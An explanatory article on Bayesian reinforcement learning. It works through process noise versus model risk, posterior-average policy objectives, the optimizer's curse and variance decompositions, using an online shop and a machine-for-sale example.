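# Choosing a policy under process noise and model uncertainty in Bayesian reinforcement learning

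## What does a decision maker with limited data not know?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose a sequence of actions in an environment that responds partly at random and whose rules the decision maker does not fully know. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the decision maker holds a probability distribution over the possible rules and updates it by Bayes' rule as data come in. *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty* (Lee, Hou and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples a car on roads whose condition changes from day to day and a home robot that must work out what its user wants while already helping. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) covers treatment recommendations for sepsis in intensive care, where the patient records are fixed and trying an unusual treatment just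 to learn from it is undesirable.

A decision maker with limited data has to choose a policy before fully understanding the environment. A good policy may still give poor results through bad luck. Or the environment may work differently from what the data suggested, in which case the policy was a poor choice from the start and will keep giving poor results.

### The decision problem when the rules are known

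The standard framework is the Markov decision process. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses an online shop as its running example, and a simplified version of that shop is enough to show the framework's parts.

A *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. Here, the customer is browsing, has bought something, or has left. An *action* is something the decision maker can do in a state, such as advertising a camera to a browsing customer. A *reward* is the number that comes with a state, here a profit of 10 for a sale and 0 otherwise. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. The process is "Markov" if these probabilities depend on nothing else, so that a customer who has browsed for an hour is as likely to buy or leave as one who arrived a minute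 ago. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a profit of 10 one step from now counts as 9 today.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action, given the current state or the history so far. "Show every browsing customer the camera" is a policy. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards from one run of the policy. If a customer ignores the first two advertisements and buys after the third, the return is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. If the customer leaves without buying, it is 0. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, which is the average over all the ways a run might go.

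Nobody has to list those runs to find the value, because the values of neighbouring states fit together. The *Bellman equation* expresses this:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The value of a state under a policy is the reward there plus the discounted average value of the next state, given the action the policy picks. Suppose the camera advertisement leads to a purchase with probability 0.3, to more browsing with probability 0.5 and to departure with probability 0.2. A purchase is worth 10 and ends the session, and a departure is worth nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a browsing customer satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × V), so V = 2.7/0.55, or about 4.91. Each state has one such equation. If the number of states is finite and the policy depends only on the current state, the equations form a linear system that a computer can solve exactly. Valdettaro and Faisal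 build their method on this fact.

When the probabilities are known, a planner can compute the best policy. It replaces the given policy's action in the Bellman equation with the best available action in each state, then solves the equation by repeated substitution, a method called value iteration. Suppose the shop could advertise a tripod instead, with probabilities of 0.2 for a purchase, 0.7 for more browsing and 0.1 for departure. Always showing the tripod has a value of 4.86, slightly less than always showing the camera. If the camera's purchase probability were 0.28 and its browsing probability 0.52, its value would be 4.74 and the tripod would be the better choice. An error of two percentage points is therefore enough to reverse the decision, and a shop that has shown the camera to only a handful of customers cannot know the probabilities that precisely.

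### From observations to a distribution over models

A *model* here is a hypothesis about the environment's dynamics that specifies the transition probabilities for every state and action. We usually assume the rewards are known. The decision maker starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models that reflects how plausible each one seemed before the data. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior* by multiplying each model's prior probability by the probability the model gave to the observed data, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one.

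*Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) gives a small example with two models. Bob owns two white mice that look identical but move between two connected cages with different, known probabilities. He puts one mouse in the cages, mouse 1 with probability 0.8 or mouse 2 with probability 0.2, and never swaps it. His friend Ray watches six moves. The mouse stays in cage 1 twice, goes from cage 1 to cage 2 twice, and comes back twice. For mouse 1 these moves have probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7, so the record has probability 0.1² × 0.9² × 0.7², about 0.004. For mouse 2 they have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the record has probability 0.01. After weighting by the prior and rescaling, Ray should believe it is mouse 1 with probability 0.61. (The paper prints 0.137, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, since its formula and figures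 yield 0.61.) Even if Ray knew which mouse it was, he would know only the probabilities of its next move, not the move itself.

Most problems do not come with a short list of candidates. Any three probabilities that add up to one could describe the camera advertisement, and the prior has to cover them all. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which Silver knew as the multidimensional Beta distribution. It has one positive parameter φ for each possible next state, and its density at the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ is proportional to

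p₁^(φ₁−1) × p₂^(φ₂−1) × p₃^(φ₃−1)

When all three parameters are 1, the density is flat, so every combination of probabilities is equally plausible. The Dirichlet is easy to update because the probability of a set of observations is also a product of powers of p₁, p₂ and p₃, so multiplying it by the prior only adds exponents. The posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, and its parameters are the prior parameters plus the observed counts.

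Suppose the shop starts from the flat prior and has shown the camera seven times. Two customers bought, four browsed on and one left.

| Next state | Prior parameter | Observed | Posterior parameter | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Browses on | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Leaves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Each posterior mean is the corresponding parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, which is 10 here. A probability with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(sum + 1). The means equal the probabilities that made the camera look slightly better than the tripod, but the standard deviation of the purchase probability is 14 percentage points, seven times the error that would reverse the ranking.

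The prior parameters act like observations made in advance, and their total determines how much real data it takes to outweigh them. Silver wanted to set them from an expert's estimates of both the mean and the variance of each probability, but with k possible next states the distribution has only k parameters, while the estimates impose 2k − 1 conditions. Silver therefore matched the means exactly and fit the variances as well as the one remaining degree of freedom allowed. In an example with four outcomes and means of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, this gave parameters of 5, 9, 14 and 19, so the expert's opinion counted as much as 47 observations.

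A flat prior can also be a strong assumption. Valdettaro and Faisal warn that when there are many possible next states, it can put far too much probability on outcomes nobody has seen. With 100 possible next states, a prior parameter of 1 for each, and seven observations that fall on three of them, the posterior mean probabilities of the 97 unseen states add up to 0.91. One remedy they cite is to make the parameter inversely proportional to the number of outcomes. With a parameter of 0.01 per state, the total falls to 0.12.

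### Where the problem came from

Work on decisions with uncertain transition probabilities began in the early 1960s, and van Hee (1978) credits the first attempts to Richard Bellman in 1961. Bellman noticed that the problem becomes an ordinary one with known probabilities if the state includes the decision maker's current distribution over models. In a report adapted from an MIT doctoral thesis, Silver complained that practically every application of Markov processes had assumed the probabilities were known exactly. *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (Martin, 1967), which began as a 1965 MIT thesis, treats the Bayesian problem at length, though van Hee reports that even examples with two states and two actions took a great deal of computing. The formulation now in general use, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, goes back to *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002). Duff's "hyperstates"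 combine the physical state with the state of knowledge, much as Bellman had proposed, and their number grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

### Noise, model risk and the effect of more data

There are two kinds of uncertainty about the shop's profit. Suppose the model with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 is true. A browsing customer is then worth 4.91 on average, but no single session returns exactly that amount. Four customers in ten leave without buying, and the rest eventually buy, for a return of 9, 8.1, 7.29 or less, depending on how long they take. This variation is called *process noise*, or aleatoric uncertainty. It is the randomness in the return that would remain even if the decision maker knew the true model.

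*Model risk*, or epistemic uncertainty, is the variation in a policy's expected return across plausible models. After seven observations, purchase probabilities of 0.16 and 0.44 both lie within about one standard deviation of the mean. If browsing and leaving split the remaining probability in the posterior's proportions, the camera policy is worth 3.1 in the first case and 6.2 in the second. This difference would remain in the average over a million customers because it comes from the models' probabilities rather than from luck.

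More data reduce model uncertainty but not process noise. If the shop collects 70 observations in the same proportions as the first seven, the standard deviation of the purchase probability falls from 0.14 to 0.05, and the corresponding range for the policy's value narrows to between 4.6 and 5.8. With 700 observations, the standard deviation is below 0.02. But if the true probabilities match the observed proportions, a third of customers will leave without buying however many sessions the shop records. More data only give a better estimate of how noisy the sessions are. Valdettaro and Faisal make the general point that, as the data grow without limit, the part of the return's variance that comes from not knowing the model tends to zero, while the part that comes from chance need not.

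Van Hee proved that the posterior converges on a single model if the decision maker keeps returning, forever, to every group of states and actions that has its own unknown distribution. If the prior treats the camera and the tripod as independent, which is the common assumption, no number of sessions advertising the camera will reduce the uncertainty about the tripod's probabilities. Since data come from whatever policy was in use when someone collected them, a large data set can contain a lot of information about the usual actions and very little about the alternatives. In hospital records, for example, the effects of treatments that doctors rarely gave stay uncertain however many patients the records cover.

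### A machine for sale

An even smaller problem shows the difficulty of choosing under both kinds of uncertainty. Someone owns a machine that earns 1 in every period it works, starting now. At the end of each period, it either survives, with probability X, or breaks down for good. X is the same in every period, but the owner does not know it and has no data on it. The owner's belief about X is uniform between 0 and 1, which is the flat Dirichlet prior for two outcomes instead of three. The discount factor is 0.9. A buyer offers 2 for the machine at the start and makes no later offers.

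The owner has two policies, to sell the machine or to run it. Selling earns 2 regardless of X. If X is known, the value V of running the machine satisfies the Bellman equation V = 1 + 0.9X × V, because the owner earns 1 now and, with probability X, is in the same position one period later. The solution is V = 1/(1 − 0.9X).

| Survival probability X | Value of running |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 |
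| 0.5 | 1.82 |
| 0.7 | 2.70 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 10.00 |

Each row of the table is a model, and the differences between the rows are model risk. Process noise is the variation in returns within each row, which the table does not show. At X = 0.5, half of all machines break down after earning 1, a quarter last for exactly two periods and return 1.9, and a few run for a long time. Because the offer lapses at once, nothing the owner learns while the machine is running can change the decision, so the owner makes a single choice under a fixed belief.

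Running the machine is worth exactly 2, the same as selling it, when X is 5/9 (about 0.56). An owner who knew X would sell below that value and keep the machine above it. Under a uniform belief about X, the probability that X is below 5/9 is 5/9, so selling is more likely than not to be the better policy. But wrongly running the machine loses at most 1 in expected return, while wrongly selling it can lose as much as 8. Because the value of running depends on X, an owner who doesn't know X needs a single score for running to compare with the 2 from selling.

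## What does averaging return over the posterior maximise?

The owner can get a single score by calculating the value of running the machine for each possible X and averaging these values over the belief about X. Under the uniform belief this average is 2.56, so the owner should turn down the offer of 2. Averaging X first gives a different result. The average of X is 0.5, and a machine with that survival probability is worth 1.82, so an owner who took this shortcut would sell. The two methods lead to different decisions for any offer between 1.82 and 2.56, although both start from the same belief.

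### The two-level objective

The Bayesian rule is to choose the policy π with the highest posterior expected value, J(π):

J(π) = Σ p(M | D) × E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | π, M ]

It is easiest to read from the right. The sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … is the return from one run. The E in front of it turns this into the policy's value if model M is true, which is the inner level. The factor p(M | D) is the posterior probability of that model, given the data D. The Σ adds up the weighted values over all models, which is the outer level. If the models form a continuous range, as the values of X do, an integral takes the place of the sum:

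J(run) = ∫ 1/(1 − 0.9x) dx from 0 to 1 = −ln(0.1)/0.9 ≈ 2.56

This score depends only on averages, so a policy worth exactly 2.56 in every model would score the same as running the machine, which is worth anything from 1 to 10 depending on X. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider family of objectives that replace the average over models with an outer risk measure, such as a quantile. A later section covers cautious objectives of this kind.

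The decision maker averages over the models first and then maximises, because they must choose a policy before anyone knows which model is true. An owner who could learn X before answering the buyer would always pick the better option and would average 2.90. This is 0.34 more than the best average without knowing X, so 0.34 is the most the owner could pay to learn X without losing on average.

It also follows that the policy with the best average return need not be the best policy in any model. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always succeeds if the robot reads the map correctly. Each model is one hypothesis about how to read such maps, and in every model the best policy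 is to follow the map as that hypothesis reads it. But if the most plausible reading has a posterior probability of 0.8, following it succeeds only 80% of the time, so looking through the windows is the better choice.

### Why a single step hides the difference

Suppose the owner will scrap the machine after two periods even if it still works. The return is 1, plus 0.9 if the machine survives the first period. For a given X the expected return is 1 + 0.9X, and the average over the uniform belief is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. An owner who knew that X was 0.5 would calculate the same expected return, even though all the uncertainty would then be process noise. So would an owner who thought X was equally likely to be 0 or 1, in which case all the uncertainty would be model risk.

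This holds for any decision with one random step. If u(s′) is the payoff in outcome s′, the posterior average is

Σ_M p(M | D) Σ_s′ P_M(s′) u(s′) = Σ_s′ [ Σ_M p(M | D) P_M(s′) ] u(s′)

The right-hand side only changes the order of the two sums. The bracket is the posterior average probability of outcome s′, and nothing else about the posterior affects the result. For one step, then, replacing the posterior with the *mean model*, the single model whose transition probabilities are the posterior averages, does not change the expected return.

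This no longer works with more steps. The chance that the machine survives two periods is X², and the average of X² is not the square of the average of X. Under the uniform belief, the average of X^t is 1/(t + 1), while a machine known to have X = 0.5 survives t periods with probability 0.5^t. The three beliefs in the table all have the same mean model.

| | X is 0.5 | X is uniform | X is 0 or 1 |
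|---|---|---|---|
| Survives 1 period | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Survives 2 periods | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Survives 5 periods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Survives 10 periods | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Value of running | 1.82 | 2.56 | 5.50 |

The steps are linked because X stays the same throughout. If the machine survives the first period, a high X becomes more plausible, and the probability that it survives the second period rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After two survivals it is 3/4. The owner does not have to notice any of this or react to it, since the policy is simply to run the machine. (A policy that does react is an adaptive policy, and it can do better still when there are later decisions to make.)

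Because of the same link, the Bellman equation does not hold if the machine's average value is treated as fixed. The machine survives a period with average probability 0.5. If it were then worth 2.56 again, the value of running it would be 1 now plus 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.56, which is 2.15 instead of 2.56. But surviving a period raises the machine's posterior average value from 2.56 to 3.46, and using that figure gives the correct result, 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 3.46 = 2.56.

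### Fixed and redrawn models

The machine, without the offer to buy it, comes from Benyamine and colleagues, who use it to distinguish two meanings of "uncertain transition probabilities". The environment may draw a model once and keep it for the whole run, or draw a new one at every step. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a fixed model, they get a value of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Applying the averaged Bellman equation once to that value gives about 1.35.

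The discrepancy disappears if the model is redrawn each period. Suppose X depends on the weather and takes a new, independent value between 0 and 1 each period. The owner then learns nothing about the next period from surviving this one. The chance of surviving t periods is the average of a product of t independent numbers, which is 0.5^t, and the value of running falls back to 1.82. The mean model therefore gives the right answer for an environment that changes at random from step to step. Benyamine and colleagues proved that, across the class of problems they study, the average over models satisfies a Bellman equation if the model is redrawn at each step but not if it is fixed.

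The environment determines which version applies. If a hospital does not know how well a drug works, it is uncertain about one constant, and drawing a new effectiveness every hour would misdescribe that uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly define their problem with a single model that stays fixed for the whole episode.

The redrawn version is still attractive because it is much easier to handle. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state both objectives and build their theory on the redrawn one, although they say their algorithm also applies to the other. They show that repeated substitution in the averaged Bellman equation converges to a single solution as long as the posterior stays fixed. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) use the mean model explicitly as an approximation, since planning with the full belief is usually intractable.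 Their agent keeps learning as it acts and solves a new mean model as its belief changes. This limits the harm from the approximation because the agent can correct an early mistake, whereas the machine's owner decides only once and cannot correct the choice later.

### What makes the gap large or small

The posterior average exceeds the mean model's value in the machine example because the curve 1/(1 − 0.9X) is convex, meaning it gets steeper as X rises. If two models, X = 0.1 and X = 0.9, are equally likely, their values are 1.10 and 5.26, which average 3.18. The model halfway between them, X = 0.5, is worth only 1.82. Raising X from 0.5 by 0.4 gains 3.44, while lowering it by 0.4 loses 0.72. Averaging X first omits this difference because the two changes in X cancel.

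The mean model can also be too optimistic. Suppose we replace the machine with a leak that costs 1 in every period until it stops by itself. The signs reverse, so the value is −1.82 under the mean model and −2.56 when averaged over the posterior. A decision maker who relies on the mean model will therefore pay too little to have the leak repaired.

For larger problems, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, derived an approximation to the gap. If rewards are known and depend only on the state, it reduces to

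posterior average ≈ v + γ²XQv

Here v is the list of state values under the mean model. The matrix X gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state from each starting state (it is not the machine's survival probability). Q combines those visits with the posterior variances and covariances of the transition probabilities. A state adds to Q only if its transition probabilities are uncertain and a run can return to it, since only then can the same unknown probability affect the run more than once. This assumes that the posterior treats the transition probabilities of different states as independent. If one unknown quantity affects several states, it can affect several steps of a run that never visits any state twice.

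For the machine, the formula gives 1.82 + 0.81 × Var(X) × 1.82³. The variance of a uniform X is 1/12, so the estimate is 2.22. This accounts for only a little over half of the true gap, because the approximation uses only the posterior's means, variances and covariances. The approximation becomes more accurate as the posterior narrows.

The gap therefore shrinks as more data reduce the posterior variance, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. Suppose the owner has records of eight one-period trials of identical machines, in which four machines survived. The mean of X is still 0.5 and the mean model still gives 1.82, but the posterior average drops from 2.56 to 1.95. Under both rules, the owner now accepts the offer of 2. With 98 trials and 49 survivals, the posterior average is 1.83.

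A longer horizon has the opposite effect, because a constant but unknown X has more periods in which to add up. These are the values under the uniform belief:

| Discount factor | Mean model | Posterior average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 4.65 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 6.91 |

As the discount factor approaches 1, the mean model's value approaches 2, while the posterior average grows without limit. A few machines with X very close to 1 account for most of that average.

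How much this matters depends on the amount of data. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, measured a closely related error on the records of a mail-order company with 1.72 million customers. They split the records into samples of about 1.6 million observations, estimated a model from each sample, and compared the value of the company's existing mailing policy under these models with its value under a model estimated from all the records. This error is the statistical bias of an estimate rather than the posterior gap, but both arise because value is not a linear function of the probabilities. The bias averaged 0.12% of the policy's value at a discount factor of 0.5 and 2.38% at 0.996. At every discount factor it was smaller than the random spread between samples, which was 3% to 6%. A company with that much data can ignore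 the nonlinearity if it only wants to evaluate its existing policy, but the owner of a single untested machine has too little data to do so.

### When the average is an honest forecast

J(π) is calculated from beliefs, so it may not match the returns a decision maker actually gets. Ghosh and colleagues state that if the true environment is drawn from the prior and the data come from that environment, then a policy's posterior average return equals its expected return in the true environment.

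The proof is short. Imagine a very large number of decision makers. For each one, nature draws a model M from the prior and then generates data D from M. Now look only at those who saw one particular data set D. By Bayes' rule, the share of them who face model M is p(M | D). They have all seen the same data, so let them all choose the same policy π. Those who face M get the value of π in M on average, and the average over the whole group is

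Σ p(M | D) × E[ return | π, M ] = J(π)

The argument holds for every D, so always picking the policy with the highest J gives the highest expected return of any rule for choosing a policy from data.

If many owners have machines whose X really is spread evenly between 0 and 1, those who run them will earn 2.56 on average, while those who trust the mean model will sell for 2. Five in nine of those who run their machines would have earned more by selling, but the others gain more in total than these owners lose.

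The proof assumes that the prior matches the frequencies with which nature produces environments. The likelihood must also correctly describe how the data arise. Hospital records break this condition if doctors chose treatments using information that the records leave out. The environment must not change between data collection and the run. The policy may depend on the environment only through D, so if a mechanic gives the owner a tip about the machine, the posterior must take the tip into account too. Finally, the decision maker must compute J exactly, whereas practical methods estimate it from a limited number of sampled models.

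Even when all of this holds, the result concerns an average over environments. An owner whose machine has X = 0.2 will earn 1.22 on average by running it, whatever the posterior was. Most decision makers also face a single environment that was not drawn from a known population, so their prior is a judgement, and the forecast is only as good as that judgement. A later section covers what happens when the judgement is wrong.

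### Why the best estimate promises too much

The usual alternative is the *best-estimate policy*. The decision maker estimates one model from the data, treats it as true and computes the optimal policy for it. Even if each policy's estimated value is right on average, the estimate for the chosen policy tends to be too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average. That option is worth 0, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on the errors. For true values one standard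 deviation apart, the 2006 paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54 in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

A planner that optimises a policy in an estimated model makes this kind of selection in every state. It tends to choose actions whose estimated probabilities and rewards happen to be too favourable. Mannor and colleagues measured this effect on the mail-order data, with a discount factor of 0.98. They estimated a model from 1% of the records, computed its optimal mailing policy, and then valued that policy again with a model estimated from the remaining records. On average, the first valuation was too high by about $2.10 per customer, or about 6.3% of the true optimal value of $33.59. The existing policy was worth $28.54, so the error was about two-fifths of what the company could gain by optimising. For the existing policy,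 which nobody had selected with the same data, the bias at this discount factor and sample size was only 0.42%.

Valuing the policy on separate data, as they did, keeps the lucky errors from inflating the forecast. It does not improve the policy, because those errors have already influenced which policy was chosen.

A correct posterior deals with both problems. Suppose a dealer wants to buy one machine from among twelve makes. Each make has its own X, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the dealer has the results of three one-period trials of each. On average, three of the twelve makes will have survived all their trials. Their estimated X is 1, which gives a best-estimate value of 10, but by Bayes' rule their average value is 4.60. A dealer who relies on the estimate to buy one of them will therefore get, on average, less than half the estimated value.

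The posterior forecast of 4.60 stays correct however many makes the dealer looks through. Selection causes bias when the forecast ignores something that affected the choice. Here the choice depends only on the trial results, and the posterior already accounts for all of them. In the proof above, π can be any function of D, including "the policy that scores highest on D", and its expected return given D is still J(π). *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) confirms this in a simulation of 10,000 experiments whose true effects came from a known normal distribution. Among the experiments that passed a significance test, the raw estimates were too high on average, while the Bayesian estimates, which used the correct prior, had no bias.

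Averaging over the posterior can also change which option ranks first. Suppose a thirteenth make survived 47 of 50 trials. Its estimated X is 0.94 and its best-estimate value is 6.5, so a dealer who goes by the estimates will prefer a make that survived three trials out of three. But the posterior average is about 6.1 for the thirteenth make and 4.6 for the other. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment for decision analysis in general, which involves putting a prior on the true values, updating it with the estimates, and ranking the options by their posterior means.

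The mean model gets only part of this benefit. Because it includes the prior, its estimate of X after three survivals out of three is 0.8 rather than 1. In a one-step decision its forecasts would equal the posterior averages and so be free of selection bias. But the dealer's machine may run for many periods, and the mean model's value for it is 3.57, about 1 less than such machines will earn on average.

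## How much of the spread in outcomes is noise and how much is model risk?

Under a uniform belief about X, running the machine returns 2.56 on average, but a single run can return anywhere from 1, if the machine breaks down at once, to 10, if it never does. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 5.67. Part of it comes from the owner's uncertainty about X, and the rest would remain even if the owner knew X.

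### Splitting the variance

Let G be the return of one run, V(M) the policy's value in model M, and J the posterior average. The distance between G and J has two parts:

G − J = (G − V(M)) + (V(M) − J)

The first bracket is the luck of the run, and the second is the difference between the true model's value and the average. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term, which is twice the product of the brackets. Within any one model, V(M) − J is a fixed number and G − V(M) averages to zero, so the cross term averages to zero as well. This leaves the law of total variance:

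Var(G) = Var_M(E[G | M]) + E_M(Var[G | M])

The first term, the variance of the expected return across models, measures model risk. The second, the variance of the return within each model, averaged over the models, measures process noise.

For the machine, the average of V² under the uniform belief is the integral of 1/(1 − 0.9x)² from 0 to 1, which is exactly 10. Model risk is therefore 10 − 2.56², or 3.45. For a known X, the variance of the return is

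0.81X(1 − X) / [(1 − 0.9X)²(1 − 0.81X)]

The variance due to noise is 0 when X is 0 or 1, because what happens to the machine is then certain. It is 1.13 at X = 0.5 and 7.45 at X = 0.9. Its average over the uniform belief is 2.21, and the remaining 61% of the total variance comes from not knowing X. The standard deviations, 1.86 for model risk and 1.49 for noise, do not sum to the total of 2.38 because only variances add.

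| What the owner knows about X | Model risk | Process noise | Share due to model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | 0 | 1.13 | 0% |
| It is 0 or 1, equally likely | 20.25 | 0 | 100% |
| Nothing (uniform belief) | 3.45 | 2.21 | 61% |
| 3 of 3 trials survived | 5.03 | 4.80 | 51% |
| 4 of 8 trials survived | 0.33 | 1.43 | 19% |
| 49 of 98 trials survived | 0.02 | 1.15 | 2% |

The last four rows start from the uniform belief. Three survivals in three trials reduce the variance of X from 0.083 to 0.027 but raise the model risk in the return, because they move the belief towards high values of X, where a small change in X greatly changes the machine's value. Model risk can rise after a particular result, but its average over all possible results of the trials cannot exceed its value before them. For the transition probabilities themselves, Ma and Lee prove that with a Dirichlet prior,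 the posterior variance falls at least as fast as 1/n and no faster than 1/n², where n is the number of observations.

The noise column also changes with the data, even though trials on other machines don't affect the owner's machine. Each entry averages the noise over the models the owner still considers plausible, so it is an estimate. The true noise could be anything from 0 to about 8, depending on X.

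### Computing the split in larger problems

Valdettaro and Faisal compute both parts for any problem with a finite number of states, known rewards and a fixed memoryless policy. Their algorithm draws a set of models from the posterior. For each one it solves the Bellman equation for the values, and then a second linear system for the variances:

var(s) = d(s) + γ² Σ P(s′ | s) var(s′)

d(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) (r(s) + γV(s′))² − V(s)²

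P already includes the policy's choice of action. The term d(s) is the variance due to the next step alone, and the discount factor is squared because multiplying a random amount by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. At X = 0.5, the machine either breaks down, for a total of 1, or survives, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 1.82 = 2.64 if we count the future at its expected value. The variance of these two equally likely results is 0.67. Since the machine returns to the same state only if it survives, var = 0.67/(1 − 0.81 × 0.5) = 1.13, as in the table.

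The algorithm then estimates J as the average of the values, process noise as the average of the variances, and model risk as the variance of the values across the sampled models. The inner level is exact, so sampling error comes only from using a limited number of models.

The work of solving the linear systems for each sampled model grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states takes about eight times as much work. Simulating many runs in each model avoids these systems, but with a discount factor of 0.999 and rewards of up to 1, each run must last almost 14,000 steps to guarantee that the discounted rewards after it total less than 0.001. Valdettaro and Faisal conclude that exact solutions are the better choice for problems with fewer than about 1,000 states, such as their sepsis problem, which has 752.

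They tested the algorithm on a small grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. At each step, the environment pushes the agent down with some probability, whatever action it takes. They varied this probability and the number of recorded moves. Model risk became small as the data set grew, and noise was higher when the push was more likely. They also tried an earlier method by Festor and colleagues (2021), which trains several neural networks to predict the distribution of returns and measures model risk by how much their predictions differ. The differences were small for every data set, even one with 25 recorded moves in a grid that has 80 possible transitions. All the networks had learned from the same estimated dynamics, so the differences between their predictions did not reflect uncertainty about those dynamics.

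In the sepsis problem, recovery earns 1 and death earns 0, with almost no discounting, so the total variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is the average survival probability. A patient with a 50% chance of survival has the same total variance whether doctors understand the treatment perfectly or know nothing about it, and the two cases differ only in how much of that variance is noise and how much is model risk.

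### Returns and values have different distributions

A variance summarises a distribution in one number, and there are two distributions here. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the distribution of returns within one model from the distribution of a policy's value across models. The machine's return distribution at X = 0.5 would look the same after a million trials that confirmed X = 0.5. The value distribution under the uniform belief runs from 1 to 10, with a probability of 0.56 below 2 and 0.11 above 5, and it shrinks to a point with enough data.

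The names can be confusing because "distributional reinforcement learning" usually means learning the return distribution. Learning it for a single estimated model leaves out model risk. For example, an owner who sees three survivals in three trials and estimates X as 1 predicts a return of 10 with no spread, while the posterior gives a variance of almost 10.

The simplest way to get a value distribution is to sample models and compute the policy's value in each one, as Valdettaro and Faisal do. Luis and colleagues instead derive a Bellman equation that links the value distributions of successive states, which a program can solve without computing every model's values separately. Their proof requires that the posterior treat different state-action pairs as independent and that no run visit a state twice. The machine example does not meet the second condition, because the machine is in the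 same working state every period. *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Luis Goncalves, 2025), a thesis that includes this work, starts with the variance of a policy's value and then moves on to the whole distribution, which allows more kinds of objective, such as those based on quantiles.

### The same split with entropy

Much of the machine-learning literature measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) gives both an entropy and a variance decomposition. In the entropy version, the total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and the noise part is the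 average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is the expected amount that observing the outcome would reveal about the model.

Under the uniform belief, the averaged probability that the machine survives its first period is 0.5, which gives an entropy of 0.69. The average entropy within a model is 0.50, so the mutual information is 0.19, or 28% of the total. If we score survival as 1 and breakdown as 0, the total variance is 1/4. Noise accounts for 1/6 and model risk for 1/12, so model risk is 33% of the total. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses the variance version for classification, one class at a time, because earlier work found that the entropy version violates some properties that a measure of uncertainty should have.

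Variance and entropy can rank the risk of returns in opposite orders, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on how far apart the outcomes are. A gamble that pays 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing has a variance of 999 and an entropy of 0.008. A coin toss for 0 or 1 has a variance of 0.25 and an entropy of 0.69. Entropy suits questions whose answers have no numerical scale, such as which disease a patient has.

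Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the choice between variance and entropy need not be arbitrary. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision maker expects after choosing the best available action. This definition gives the variance when the task is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

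### What counts as noise depends on the models considered

Suppose a manufacturer has tested thousands of machines for one period each, and half of them survived. An owner who assumes that all the machines share one X will conclude that X is 0.5, with almost no model risk and a noise variance of 1.13. But the test records would look the same if the factory produced equal numbers of two kinds of machine, sound ones that never fail and faulty ones that fail in the first period. An owner who knew about the two kinds would face a variance of 20.25, all of it from not knowing which kind they had, and might be able to find out from the serial number. The owner who assumes a single X attributes the difference between machines to luck and values the machine at 1.82 instead of 5.50.

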